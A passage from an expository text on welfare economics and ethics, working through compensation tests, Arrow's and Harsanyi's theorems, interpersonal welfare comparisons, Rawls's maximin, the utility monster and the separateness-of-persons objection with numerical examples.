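If we move from Y to X, Dan gains and Eve loses. Dan could compensate Eve by handing over some of his goods, which would leave them with 4 and 5. Both would then be better off than under Y, so X is better than Y. But if we move from X to Y, Eve gains and Dan loses. Eve could compensate Dan, leaving them with 7 and 3, and both would be better off than under X. So Y is better than X.

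This can happen because X and Y contain different goods. Under X, Dan has things that Eve badly wants and he can easily spare, and under Y their positions are reversed. Each option is therefore poor as it stands but good after redistribution, and Kaldor's test always compares one option after redistribution with the other as it stands.

Hicks's variant rejects both moves, because in each case the losers could bribe the gainers not to move. Scitovsky proposed requiring a change to pass both tests, which leaves X and Y unranked. This removes the contradiction between two options, but William Gorman showed in 1955 that the combined test can still rank three options inconsistently. It ranks the following options in a circle, assuming that the redistributions in the table are the only possible ones.

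| Option | Dan and Eve as things stand | Dan and Eve after redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| K | 6, 2 | 3, 7 |
| L | 5, 4 | 7, 3 |
| M | 2, 6 | 5, 5 |

L beats K, because redistributing L's goods can give 7 and 3, which is better for both people than K's 6 and 2, while no redistribution of K's goods is at least as good for both as L's 5 and 4. In the same way, M beats L, because M's goods can be redistributed to give 5 and 5 against L's 5 and 4, and K beats M, because K's goods can be redistributed to give 3 and 7 against M's 2 and 6. Whichever option a government picks, another beats it on both tests.

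*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) discusses the usual way of evaluating a change in prices. Economists estimate how much money each consumer could give up after the change and be exactly as well off as before, and they approve the change if the average is positive. This method can rank one set of prices above another when economists compare each with the status quo, but below it when they compare the two directly.

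They recommend looking at the median as well, partly because it doesn't require comparing the strength of different people's preferences. But the median avoids this comparison by ignoring how much people lose. A change that gives 51 people £1 each and costs 49 people £1,000 each has a positive median effect.

### When nobody pays the compensation

A second objection to the compensation tests would apply even if they never gave inconsistent rankings. If the gainers pay the compensation, the change is a Pareto improvement and we don't need Kaldor's test. If they don't pay, the losers, such as the landlords or the twelve residents who lose their homes to the road, are still worse off, even though they could have been compensated.

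The tests also tend to favour the rich, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because rich people can offer more for what they want. Suppose a millionaire would pay up to £500,000 for a private airstrip, and each of the hundred villagers nearby would accept the noise for £2,000. The airstrip passes Kaldor's test with £300,000 to spare. Now suppose the villagers want a bus service that would transform their lives, but they can afford only £50 each, and the millionaire would want £10,000 to accept buses passing his house. The bus service fails the test because the villagers can offer only £5,000 in total. Cost-benefit analysis adds up what people would pay, so it has the same bias unless analysts correct for it.

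One of the three replies HET Website describes is to require the gainers to actually compensate the losers, which removes the difference between Kaldor's test and the Pareto principle.

Another reply, from Hicks, is that people who lose from one change will gain from others, so everyone will benefit in the long run if a society applies the test consistently. This could work if gains and losses fell on people at random. If each of a hundred reforms gave a person £3 or cost them £1 with equal probability, the chance of that person losing overall would be less than one in a million. But the airstrip and the bus suggest that the losses won't fall at random, because the test keeps favouring people who can pay. Little objected more generally that nothing guarantees the losers a later gain.

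The third reply is that the tests only show what is economically possible, and policymakers must decide on other grounds whether to make the change and whether to force the gainers to pay. This is a reasonable defence, close to what Hicks said in 1939. He regretted that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims", but he did not think that compensation was always due. He thought that whether to pay it was a question about distribution, on which people's interests conflict and no principle would satisfy everyone. He advised economists to consider each reform together with a plan for compensation, and to count any loss of production the plan would cause. On this reading, the tests provide useful information about whether the gains are large enough to compensate the losers, but they don't show whether the airstrip is an improvement if the villagers get nothing.

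### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow asked a more general question in 1951. If we know only how each person ranks the options, is there any acceptable rule for combining these rankings into a single ranking for the group?

Majority voting can produce cyclical preferences. Suppose one person ranks a park above a school above a clinic, another ranks them school, clinic, park, and a third clinic, park, school. Then two of the three prefer the park to the school, two prefer the school to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the park. Majority voting avoids this problem when people's preferences line up along a single dimension, such as left to right in politics, but disputes over who gets what rarely have this form. If three selfish people vote on how to split £100, any split loses to another that takes money from one of them and shares it between the other two.

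Arrow proved that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. With at least two people and more than two options, no rule that gives a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are can satisfy all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher (the weak Pareto principle).
- The ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of other options (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
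- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the rule always follows, whatever everyone else wants.

The independence condition rules out many familiar methods. Suppose each voter gives two points to their favourite option, one to the next and none to the last. Three people rank the options park, school, clinic, and two rank them school, clinic, park. The school beats the park by seven points to six. If those two people now move the clinic to last place, the park beats the school by eight points to seven, although nobody has changed how they rank the park against the school.

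We can see roughly why the theorem holds by considering only Ann and Cal. Ann prefers Q to R and Cal prefers R to Q. Suppose the rule sides with Ann. By independence, it must side with her whenever they disagree in this way about Q and R, however little she gains or however much he loses. Now add an option V that both prefer to Q. The rule ranks V above Q because they agree, and Q above R because it sides with Ann, so it must rank V above R. We haven't specified whether Cal prefers V or R, so the rule follows Ann's preference between them whatever his is. Repeating the argument with other options shows that she is a dictator over all of them.

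Declaring Q and R equally good doesn't help. V would still be better than Q, so it would have to be better than R too, even if Cal much preferred R. The rule would then follow Ann's preference over Cal's in that conflict, and the rest of the argument would be unchanged.

Arrow's rules use only each person's ranking of the options, not the size of anyone's gain or loss. They treat a case where Ann gains ten points and Cal loses three the same as one where Ann gains a tenth of a point and Cal loses everything, because the two people's rankings are the same in both. So the theorem doesn't prove that we can't weigh interests fairly.

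### Which comparisons allow which rules

The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework in 1970 by letting a rule use information about how well off people are, as well as their preferences. We can then identify which comparisons a given rule depends on. A rule depends on a comparison if its verdict could change when we rewrite the welfare numbers without preserving that comparison.

A sum of gains and losses is meaningless unless we can compare the size of one person's gain with the size of another's loss. Moving from R to Q gives Ann ten points and takes three from Cal, so the total is seven points higher under Q. If we can't compare a point for Cal with a point for Ann, we can multiply all of Cal's numbers by ten, just as we could measure his height in millimetres instead of centimetres. His ranking of the options and the relative sizes of his gains and losses stay the same. But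 he now loses 30 points when Ann gains ten, so the total is 20 points higher under R.

However, we don't need to know who is better off to compare the sums. If we add 100 points to Cal's welfare under every option, he goes from worst-off to best-off, but he still loses three points in moving from R to Q. Q's total is still seven points higher.

The reverse is true of the rule that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, which economists call maximin. To apply it, we have to know who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. It favours R, where the lowest level is Cal's four points, over S, where it is two, and Q, where it is one. If we replace every number with its logarithm, the levels stay in the same order, so maximin still favours R. But the sum switches from Q to R, because adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the original numbers, and R has the largest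 product.

| What we can compare between people | Example of such a comparison | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | The Pareto principles |
| Levels | Cal is worse off than Ann under R | Maximin |
| Differences | Ann gains more than Cal loses when we move from R to Q | The sum |
| Levels and differences | Both of the above | Rules that weigh gains and losses according to who is worse off |

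If we rank options by the product of people's welfare levels, which favours R, the ranking doesn't depend on the units of each person's scale, but it does depend on where the scale starts. If we multiply Cal's numbers by ten, every product becomes ten times as large and the ranking doesn't change. But if we add ten points to Cal's welfare under every option, the product is 420 for R and 880 for Q, so the ranking reverses. Anyone who uses this rule needs to say what level of welfare counts as zero for each person, and that choice affects how much a loss to that person matters.

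So people who reject comparisons have no neutral way of deciding between Q and R. Sen's framework also leaves open what the numbers measure, which could be happiness, resources or what people are able to do.

### Ways of making the comparison

**Measured experience.** If welfare consists in how people feel, we could look for a unit of feeling. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice, and took as a first principle that this increase is equal for everyone. Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2024), illustrates the idea with coffee. Someone who likes two spoons of sugar can't taste the difference between 2 and 1.95 spoons, or between 1.95 and 1.9, but may prefer 2 to 1.9. We could measure the difference between two experiences by counting the barely noticeable steps between them.

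Ng argues for Edgeworth's principle from a weaker one. Ng thinks an option must be better if at least half of a population can tell that they are better off under it and nobody else can tell that they are worse off. If small changes in welfare never make a sudden difference to the value of an outcome, it follows that an outcome stays equally good when half the people go up by one barely unnoticeable step and the other half go down by one. Suppose there are four people. We raise the first and second by one step and lower the third and fourth, then raise the first and third and lower the second and fourth. The first person ends up two steps higher, the fourth ends up two steps lower, and the other two are back where they began. Since neither change made the outcome better or worse, two steps for one person must count the same as two steps for another.

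The main objection to Ng's principle is that the number of steps a person can notice may not match how much they feel. A wine taster may notice twenty grades of quality where a friend notices five, without enjoying good wine four times as much. Ng's principle can't answer this objection because it assumes that noticeable steps are what matter. Other measures have a similar problem. We can use brain scans or happiness scores out of ten to compare two people only if we assume that the same reading means the same feeling in both. This was the point of Robbins's remark about blood, which shows that every measure needs such an assumption, but not that all such assumptions are equally doubtful.

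**Equal ranges.** Another proposal is to give everyone's scale the same length, for instance by setting each person's worst possible life at zero and their best at one. Nobody's interests can then dominate just because their numbers are larger. But some people may be capable of more welfare than others. If illness limits a person to mild pleasures, her best possible life would get the same score as that of somebody with far better prospects, and the scale would exaggerate her gains and losses.

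Setting the ends of the scale at the best and worst available options is worse. Ann would score zero under R and one under Q, and Cal the reverse, so Q and R would tie. If a new option offered Cal ten points, his three-point loss under Q would shrink from the whole of his scale to a third of it, and Q would beat R even though nothing about either option had changed.

The economist Abba Lerner offered a different reason in 1944 for treating people's capacities as equal. If we have no idea who gets more satisfaction from money, each person is equally likely to be the one who does. Suppose two people share £100, each person's satisfaction is proportional to the square root of their money, and one of them gets twice as much satisfaction from any given sum as the other, but we don't know which. An equal split gives a total of about 21.2. An £80 to £20 split gives 22.4 if the larger share goes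 to the right person and 17.9 if it goes to the wrong one, an average of 20.1, so the equal split is the better bet. The argument doesn't apply when we have evidence about who would benefit more, as when a doctor can see that one patient is in more pain than another.

**Preferences about being in another's position.** To say that Jones is better off than Smith may just mean that it is better to be Jones than to be Smith. We could then compare people by asking which of them we would rather be, if we took on their tastes and circumstances as well as their possessions. John Harsanyi used this kind of imagined exchange. One advantage of the method is that we already do something like it when we imagine ourselves in another person's position.

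People may disagree about which life they would prefer. A banker and a monk might each prefer their own life, even if both fully understand what the other's is like. We would then have to decide whose preference to use. If we tell them to set their own values aside and consider only how well each life goes for the person who lives it, we are asking them to make the comparison that their preferences were supposed to provide.

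A more modest version avoids this by comparing only what people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes moving goods from Jones to Smith when both would rather have Jones's goods than Smith's. Their preferences alone seem to give a good reason to favour Smith. This approach avoids Arrow's theorem by dropping the independence condition, since it uses their preferences about an option in which they swap goods. But it can't be used when each prefers their own goods, and it doesn't account for the possibility that Smith may be much less happy than Jones even with identical goods.

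**Objective goods.** We could instead compare things that outsiders can observe, such as income, years of healthy life or education. Public bodies often have to do this, because they can't find out how millions of people feel. But the same goods can benefit different people by very different amounts. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need a higher income than her neighbour to get around equally well. Sen proposes looking at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, which deals with this case better than comparing incomes.

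But it leaves open how to weigh one good against another. If Ann has better health and Bob has more education, we can't say who is better off without deciding how much each good matters. People who think welfare consists in happiness or in getting what one wants will add that these goods are only means to welfare. Objective-list theorists can reject that objection, but they still need the weights.

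### How precise the comparison has to be

None of these methods gives exact figures, but we may not need them to choose. If we keep Ann's scale fixed and vary how many of her points one of Cal's points is worth, the sum ranks the three options as follows.

| Value of one of Cal's points | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Less than 1½ | Q, S, R |
| Between 1½ and 3⅓ | Q, R, S |
| Between 3⅓ and 7 | R, Q, S |
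| More than 7 | R, S, Q |

Suppose we are confident that a point for Cal is worth somewhere between half a point and two points for Ann. Then we can't say whether S or R has the greater total, but Q has the greatest total at every value in that range. An official who wants to maximise the sum can choose Q without narrowing the range further.

Some comparisons are easier still. Ng points out that your preference for a harmless ant bite over falling into boiling water is surely at least a hundred times as strong as his preference for avoiding an ant bite. We can accept this without a unit for measuring feeling. Robbins's doubts have the most force in closer cases, where a modest error could change the verdict.

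The road is one of these. With 20,000 commuters and twelve residents, building it does more good than harm in total as long as losing a home is less than about 1,667 times as bad for a resident as saving ten minutes a day is good for a commuter. The officials in the earlier example agreed on a figure of 1,000. Someone who has seen an eviction might well put it at 3,000, in which case the total harm would be greater than the total benefit.

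## Adding up welfare: the utilitarian rule and the arguments for it

Utilitarians settle cases like the road by adding up everyone's welfare. According to the sum rule, one outcome is better than another if and only if its total welfare is higher. For Ann, Ben and Cal, the totals are 22 points in Q, 16 in S and 15 in R, so Q is the best outcome and R is the worst. If the population is fixed, adding up gains and losses gives the same ranking.

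The rule agrees with the Pareto principles wherever they apply, because the total rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. It also ranks outcomes that those principles leave unranked. But its ranking doesn't depend on who has the points. If Ann had eight points and Ben and Cal had seven each, the total would again be 22, so under the rule this outcome is exactly as good as Q, in which Ann has sixteen and Cal has one.

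### Why the rule often favours equal incomes

Utilitarians have often wanted incomes to be fairly equal because they agree with Bentham that each extra pound does a person less good than the last. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. One simple formula with this property sets welfare equal to the natural logarithm of income. A rise from £10,000 to £20,000 then adds as much welfare as a rise from £40,000 to £80,000, because both double the person's income.

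Suppose we take £10,000 from someone with £80,000 and give it to someone with £10,000. The first person's welfare falls by about 0.13 and the second person's rises by about 0.69, so the total rises by about 0.56. The transfer would be worthwhile even if most of the money were lost in the transfer, since the second person needs only about £1,430 to gain the 0.13 that the first person loses.

If no money disappears, total welfare keeps rising until both people have £45,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to measure the cost of the original inequality by finding the equal income that would produce the same total welfare, which here is about £28,300 each. Someone who follows the sum rule would therefore give up to 37% of the pair's combined income to make their incomes equal.

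But a utilitarian doesn't value equality itself, and the argument for equal incomes depends on both people getting the same welfare from the same income. Suppose a disability means that the second person gets only half as much welfare as the first from any income. The best division of the £90,000 is then £60,000 for the first person and £30,000 for the second, even though the second would already be worse off than the first if their incomes were equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls taxing disabled people for the benefit of others a paradoxical but typical consequence of utilitarian policies. The sum rule can also give a disabled person more than an equal share, because extra money may do more for her than for anybody else if it pays for a ramp that lets her leave the house.

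### Harsanyi's impartial observer

None of this explains why the total should decide which outcome is better. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that the classical utilitarians said very little about it. Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad tendencies of an act for each person, but did not say why. Mill appealed to arithmetic, but adding up amounts of happiness doesn't show that an outcome with a larger total is better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit the economist John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for judging outcomes by total welfare.

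Harsanyi gave the first of his two arguments in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking* (1953). Imagine an observer who has to choose between Q, S and R knowing that she will then become Ann, Ben or Cal, with a one-third chance of each. She has reason to care about all three, since she could be any of them, and no reason to favour one over another. Harsanyi thought her preferences would therefore match the moral point of view.

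The observer is choosing between gambles. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, she should multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. If the numbers in our table are her utilities, this gives 7⅓ for Q, 5⅓ for S and 5 for R. These are the average welfare levels, so she chooses the option with the greatest total welfare.

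The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get such utilities from preferences between gambles. Ann's levels are 6 in R, 9 in S and 16 in Q, so S is three-tenths of the way from R to Q. If these are her utilities, she is indifferent between S for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of Q and a 70% chance of R. If she is instead indifferent when the chance of Q is 60%, S has to be six-tenths of the way up, at 12.

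The method works for anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions. The most disputed condition is that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. The zero and unit of the scale remain arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale.

Harsanyi also assumed that when the observer considers gambles in which she would certainly be Ann, she ranks them by how good they are for Ann, and likewise for the others. Her utilities for being each person then match that person's own utilities, except that the zero and unit may differ.

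### Rawls's reply

John Rawls also asked what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance" that hid their place in society, but he denied that they would maximise the average. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that they would follow maximin, the rule of making the worst position as good as possible. In our table, they would choose R. Rawls himself applied maximin to what he called primary goods, such as income and liberties, rather than to welfare.

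Rawls thought this much caution was reasonable because of three features of the choice. The people behind his veil of ignorance don't know how likely they are to end up in each position. They can secure an acceptable minimum and care little about getting more. And some of the alternatives could leave them with lives they would find intolerable.

Harsanyi replied that the maximin rule is absurd as a general guide to decisions under uncertainty. Someone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane there might crash. Behind the veil, they would reject an outcome that took a hundredth of a point from Cal and gave Ann a thousand points. Rawls can answer the first example by saying that he recommended maximin only for the choice behind the veil. The second is harder for him to answer if we apply the rule to welfare, as we must to use it on our table.

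Much of the dispute is about how to set up the choice. Giving the observer an equal chance of being each person seems enough to exclude bias, and it is not clear why impartiality would also require hiding the probabilities from her. But Rawls can resist Harsanyi's conclusion without hiding them. Suppose that the numbers in the table measure welfare independently of gambles, and that the observer is cautious, so her utility for each position is the logarithm of its welfare. She knows the probabilities and maximises expected utility, but she chooses R, which has the largest sum of logarithms. If she were cautious enough, her choices would come as close as we like to maximin. So Harsanyi has shown that she maximises the average of her utilities, but not that she maximises average welfare.

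Some critics also doubt that a self-interested choice made in ignorance can show what is better for a group of separate people. Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore this separateness.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's other argument, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), needs neither an observer nor a veil. It concerns prospects, which are gambles with known probabilities over outcomes. Harsanyi wrote about preferences between prospects, but we can follow Greaves and ask which prospects are better. The theorem has three assumptions:

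- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person satisfies expected utility theory.
- The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall does so too.
- A prospect is at least as good overall if it is at least as good for everyone, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone.

It follows that we can measure how good an outcome is overall by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights.

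We can see why by considering only Ann and Cal and the four outcomes below, where *a* is how much better A is overall than O, and *c* is how much better C is overall than O.

| Outcome | Ann's utility | Cal's utility | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | *a* |
| C | 0 | 1 | *c* |
| X | 1 | 1 | to be found |

A coin flip between A and C gives Ann and Cal each a 50% chance of getting one point, and so does a coin flip between O and X. The two gambles are therefore equally good for each person, so by the third assumption they are equally good overall. By the second assumption, the overall value of each gamble is the average of the values of its two outcomes. The average of the values of O and X must therefore equal the average of *a* and *c*. Since O has a value of zero, X has a value of *a* + *c*.

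A similar argument covers benefits of other sizes. An outcome that gives Ann a third of a point and Cal nothing is as good for each of them as a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of O, so its overall value is a third of *a*. Together, the two results imply that an outcome that gives Ann *m* points and Cal *n* points has an overall value of *am* + *cn*. The third assumption implies that *a* and *c* are positive. The general proof covers any number of people and doesn't require these outcomes to be available.

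Unanimity could not rank Q, S and R when we applied it only to outcomes. Applying it to gambles as well gives us many more cases where nobody's interests conflict, and the second assumption then extends the results to cases where they do. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey explain that Harsanyi avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem by considering only preferences that satisfy expected utility theory and by dropping the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

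An egalitarian is likely to object to the coin flips. Flipping between O and X always leaves Ann and Cal equally well off, while flipping between A and C always leaves one of them ahead. The egalitarian may think the first gamble is better overall, although it is no better for either person, and would then have to reject the third assumption for gambles. Greaves agrees that people who think equality matters in itself have a principled reason to do so. Other critics reject the second assumption. The economist Peter Diamond did so because he thought giving people a fair chance could make a prospect better. The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it becomes an impossibility theorem if people disagree about how likely the outcomes are.

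The three assumptions establish only a weighted sum. Nothing in the proof makes *a* equal to *c*, because we constructed Ann's and Cal's scales separately and could have chosen a different unit for either. The weights can change the ranking, since R beats Q once a point for Cal counts for more than 3⅓ of Ann's. Greaves accepts this objection. To reach the ordinary sum rule, Harsanyi needs two things the theorem doesn't provide: a common unit for different people's welfare and a principle of impartiality that gives everyone's units the same weight.

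### When the assumptions are only roughly true

A government might respect unanimous preferences in most cases but make small exceptions, for instance to keep a promise that no longer benefits anyone. Nascimento (2026) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that the values it assigns to outcomes must still be close to a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose that whenever one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, the government's value for the first is at most ε lower than its value for the second. Then some weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, with no negative weights, is within ε/2 of the government's value for every outcome. The converse is also true.

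Suppose Dan's utilities for three outcomes are 1, 0 and 0, Eve's are 0, 1 and 1, and the government's are 0, 0.9 and 1. Dan and Eve are indifferent between the last two outcomes, but the government prefers the third by 0.1, so ε is 0.1. If we multiply Eve's utilities by 0.9, give Dan no weight and add 0.05, we get 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95. Each number differs from the government's by 0.05, as the theorem implies.

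Nascimento also shows that, under some technical conditions, the distance from a set of social values to the nearest weighted sum of this kind is exactly half the largest violation of unanimity. So anyone whose values are far from every weighted sum must also override unanimity by a lot. Suppose a government sees no value in benefiting Ann or Cal alone, and gives O, A and C a value of 0 and X a value of 1. It values the flip between O and X at ½ and the flip between A and C at 0, though both flips are equally good for each person. This violation of ½ is large on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weighted sum differs from the government's values by at least ¼ for some option.

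The result is a reply to critics who say that Harsanyi's conclusion depends on his unanimity condition holding perfectly. It doesn't help against those who reject expected utility theory for the overall ranking, because Nascimento, like Harsanyi, assumes it.

### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities derived from people's preferences between gambles, but utilitarians want to add up welfare. Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi had not shown that the two are the same, and the economist John Weymark later formalized the objection.

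The two measures must rank the outcomes in the same order, because a better outcome for Ann gets a higher number on both. But they may differ on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose Ann's welfare really is 6, 9 and 16 in R, S and Q, but it is better for her to play safe, so the value of a gamble for her depends on the logarithms of these numbers. A gamble between Q and R is then as good for her as S only if it offers about a 41% chance of Q, not 30%. Suppose the same is true of Ben and Cal, and we give everyone equal weight. All the assumptions of the theorem hold, but it implies that we should add the logarithms of people's welfare, which ranks R first and Q last. Utilitarians reject formulas like this, which transform welfare before adding it.

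Harsanyi did not really answer the objection. He complained that Sen would evaluate policies by adding these utilities while refusing to call them welfare, and called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen had already explained, in an invented dialogue in a 1976 paper, that his own welfare numbers came from introspection and not from anyone's observed behaviour. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) report that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's criticism without examining it, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to respond.

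The philosopher John Broome offers a better reply on Harsanyi's behalf. We know what it means for Q to be better for Ann than S, but it is much less clear what it means for the step from S to Q to be twice as large as the step from R to S. In a passage that Greaves quotes, Broome writes, "I doubt we have a clear intuitive concept of good that is quantitative". We can use gambles to define such a concept. If S is exactly as good for Ann as a 41% chance of Q and a 59% chance of R, we can say that S is 41% of the way from R to Q. This doesn't contradict any other fact about the distance, because there is no other fact about it.

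Greaves develops a similar view with an example about moving boxes. A cubic box that is "twice as big" as another needs a door twice as wide if "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, but not if it refers to volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which is meant. Greaves thinks that "well-being" was indeterminate in the same way before economists had expected utility theory, and that Harsanyi made it precise without replacing it with a different concept. She considers other ways to make it precise, such as counting the steps between states of happiness, but sees no reason to expect the number of steps to measure how much a change matters. Weights in gambles do measure this, because they reflect how much risk of a loss is worth accepting for a gain.

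In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark grants that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that Sen and Weymark himself had ignored, but he doesn't think it gives Harsanyi the moral argument he needs.

Broome's reply also restricts how a utilitarian can measure welfare. In the example where everyone is better off playing safe, he would say that the logarithms measure how good the outcomes are for people, so the total is greatest in R. This keeps the sum rule but changes the numbers we add, and it reverses the verdict about Q. So a utilitarian can't measure welfare another way, such as with happiness surveys or by counting noticeable steps, and then cite Harsanyi as the reason to add up the results. She would first have to show that the measurements agree with how good various gambles are for people.

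### Whether welfare has a sum

Saying that Q contains 22 points of welfare suggests that there is a total amount of welfare, which grows as more people do well. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, asks whether such a total exists. Two objects at 2°C don't have a combined temperature of 4°C. We can add changes in temperature, but adding the temperatures themselves makes no sense on a scale with an arbitrary zero. We can add lengths because two rods laid end to end are as long as the sum of their lengths. Nebel looks for a way of combining lives that would let us add welfare as we add lengths.

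One candidate is a single long life, with one stretch as good as Ann's whole life and another as good as Cal's. But this works only if the value of a life is the sum of the values of its parts. A life that starts badly and ends well would then be no better than one with the same parts in reverse order, and a long enough series of barely worthwhile days would be better than any wonderful life. We could instead imagine one person living Ann's life and then Cal's, with no memory of Ann's. But this approach implies that anyone with a good life would be better off living it again and again.

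Another candidate is to combine the lives into one population. Measuring how good that population is assumes that its value is the sum of its members' welfare, which an egalitarian who cares about both total welfare and equality can't accept. We could instead measure how much welfare the population contains, but this assumes that there is a total amount to measure. Nebel's last proposal combines the basic facts that make lives go well, but it requires us to find equally good facts that could all be true of one person without affecting one another's value. He ends up unsure whether welfare has a sum.

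The sum rule doesn't need a zero point for welfare as long as the population is fixed. Nebel agrees that we can add people's gains and losses if we can compare their sizes, and that is enough to rank Q above S even if "22 points" refers to nothing. The zero point matters when some people exist under only one option, because we then have to decide whether an extra life raises or lowers the total.

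Nebel's doubts undermine one natural defence of the rule, that welfare is good and so more of it must be better. If there is no total amount of welfare, there can't be more or less of it. Harsanyi's arguments are unaffected because they start from what is good for each person and don't depend on a total.

### The utility monster

Robert Nozick tried to show that adding up welfare leads to terrible conclusions however we measure it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a "utility monster", a creature that always gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Suppose a thousand people have ten points of welfare each, and a monster would gain 20,000 points by eating all their food, which would reduce their welfare to zero. They would lose 10,000 points in total, so the sum rule implies the outcome is better if the monster eats the food.

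Utilitarians often reply that no such creature exists, because everyone we know of gets less out of each extra meal or pound. Diminishing returns matter for policy, but they don't remove the problem. Suppose the monster has them too, and its welfare is a thousand times the logarithm of its income, while the welfare of each of the thousand people is the logarithm of theirs. To maximise total welfare, we would have to give the monster half of all income, leaving each other person with about half of an equal share. That is less extreme than starvation, but many people would still find it unfair.

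Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we can't really imagine what the example describes. We can picture a very happy person, but not a life millions of times as worthwhile as ours. When we try, we probably think of a greedy human being with an enormous appetite, and rightly refuse to starve anyone for his sake. Our reaction also seems to change when the example involves suffering instead of pleasure. If a creature were in agony a million times worse than a headache, and a thousand people could end it by accepting a headache each, most of us would think they should. So we don't always object when one individual's interests outweigh those of many others. The objection is more convincing when the monster is already well off and the others have to give up everything they have.

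Harsanyi's approach suggests another answer. Suppose you have an equal chance of being any of the 1,001 individuals, the monster included. If the monster eats, you have a 1 in 1,001 chance of 20,000 points and otherwise get nothing, for an expected value of about 20 points. If the monster goes without food, it gets zero points, but you are almost certain to be one of the people who get ten. If you would refuse the first gamble however wonderful the monster's life was, then its life can't be worth 20,000 points to you on a scale based on gambles, and the example misdescribes the case. If you would accept the gamble, you can't say that the monster's gain is too small to be worth the risk. But you may still doubt that it justifies starving a thousand other people, who never chose that risk and will get nothing from the monster's happiness.

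## The objection that adding ignores the separateness of persons

Someone who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to avoid a worse toothache later. In a passage that Rawls quotes in *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked why it would be less rational to choose a similar pain for Jones, if that were the only way to spare Robinson a toothache. The obvious answer is that Jones would gain nothing from the pain. Jones and Robinson lead separate lives. Many philosophers think utilitarians go wrong by ignoring this fact, which they call the separateness of persons.

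In *One by one*, Steuwer adapts an example from Nagel to contrast tradeoffs within one person's life with tradeoffs between people. A child has a painful disability, and the parents can get treatment by moving to the city, where the child would lose friends and the comfort of the countryside. They should move if the treatment would do the child more good than the move would do harm. Now suppose they have two children, and the healthy one would bear the burdens of moving. Steuwer thinks it plausible that the parents may move even if the healthy child would lose somewhat more than the disabled child would gain. The sum rule treats the two families alike, because it depends only on the sizes of the gain and the loss.

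### Rawls's charge

Rawls thought that the most natural route to utilitarianism goes like this:

1. A person may rightly accept a loss at one time for a greater gain at another, because what matters to him is how well his life goes as a whole.
2. A society's welfare consists of its members' satisfactions, much as a person's welfare consists of satisfactions at different times. So a society may also accept losses in one place for greater gains in another.
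3. To weigh these gains and losses, we imagine an impartial spectator who sympathises perfectly with everyone and feels each person's desires as if they were her own. The pains she imagines cancel out the pleasures, and she approves of whatever leaves the greatest net sum.

The spectator decides as one person with one set of desires would, so Rawls concluded that this reasoning fuses many people into one. He wrote, "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." He thought the right principle for anything depends on what kind of thing it is. A society is made up of separate people with their own aims, so we shouldn't expect a principle that suits one person's choices to suit a society's.

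Robert Nozick wrote that there are only individual people, and no "social entity" that makes a sacrifice for its own later good. A person we use to benefit others, he argued, has no other life in which to enjoy the benefit. Nagel thought that treating different people's interests as if they belonged to one person distorts the moral claim each person has on an option. He suggested looking at each outcome from every person's point of view and choosing the one that is least unacceptable to the person who has most reason to reject it.

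These writers seem to have at least four complaints in mind, and utilitarians need a different reply to each.

### Treating society as one person

Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, point out that many arguments for utilitarianism don't start from one person's choices. Smart's question about the dentist seems to start there. But Sidgwick, as Steuwer reports, treated the distinction between persons as fundamental to what it is rational for an individual to do, and denied that an egoist who accepts sacrifices for his own future must also accept them for other people. Sidgwick wasn't entirely consistent about this, since he also compared the universal good, made up of different people's goods, to a single person's good, made up of goods at different times.

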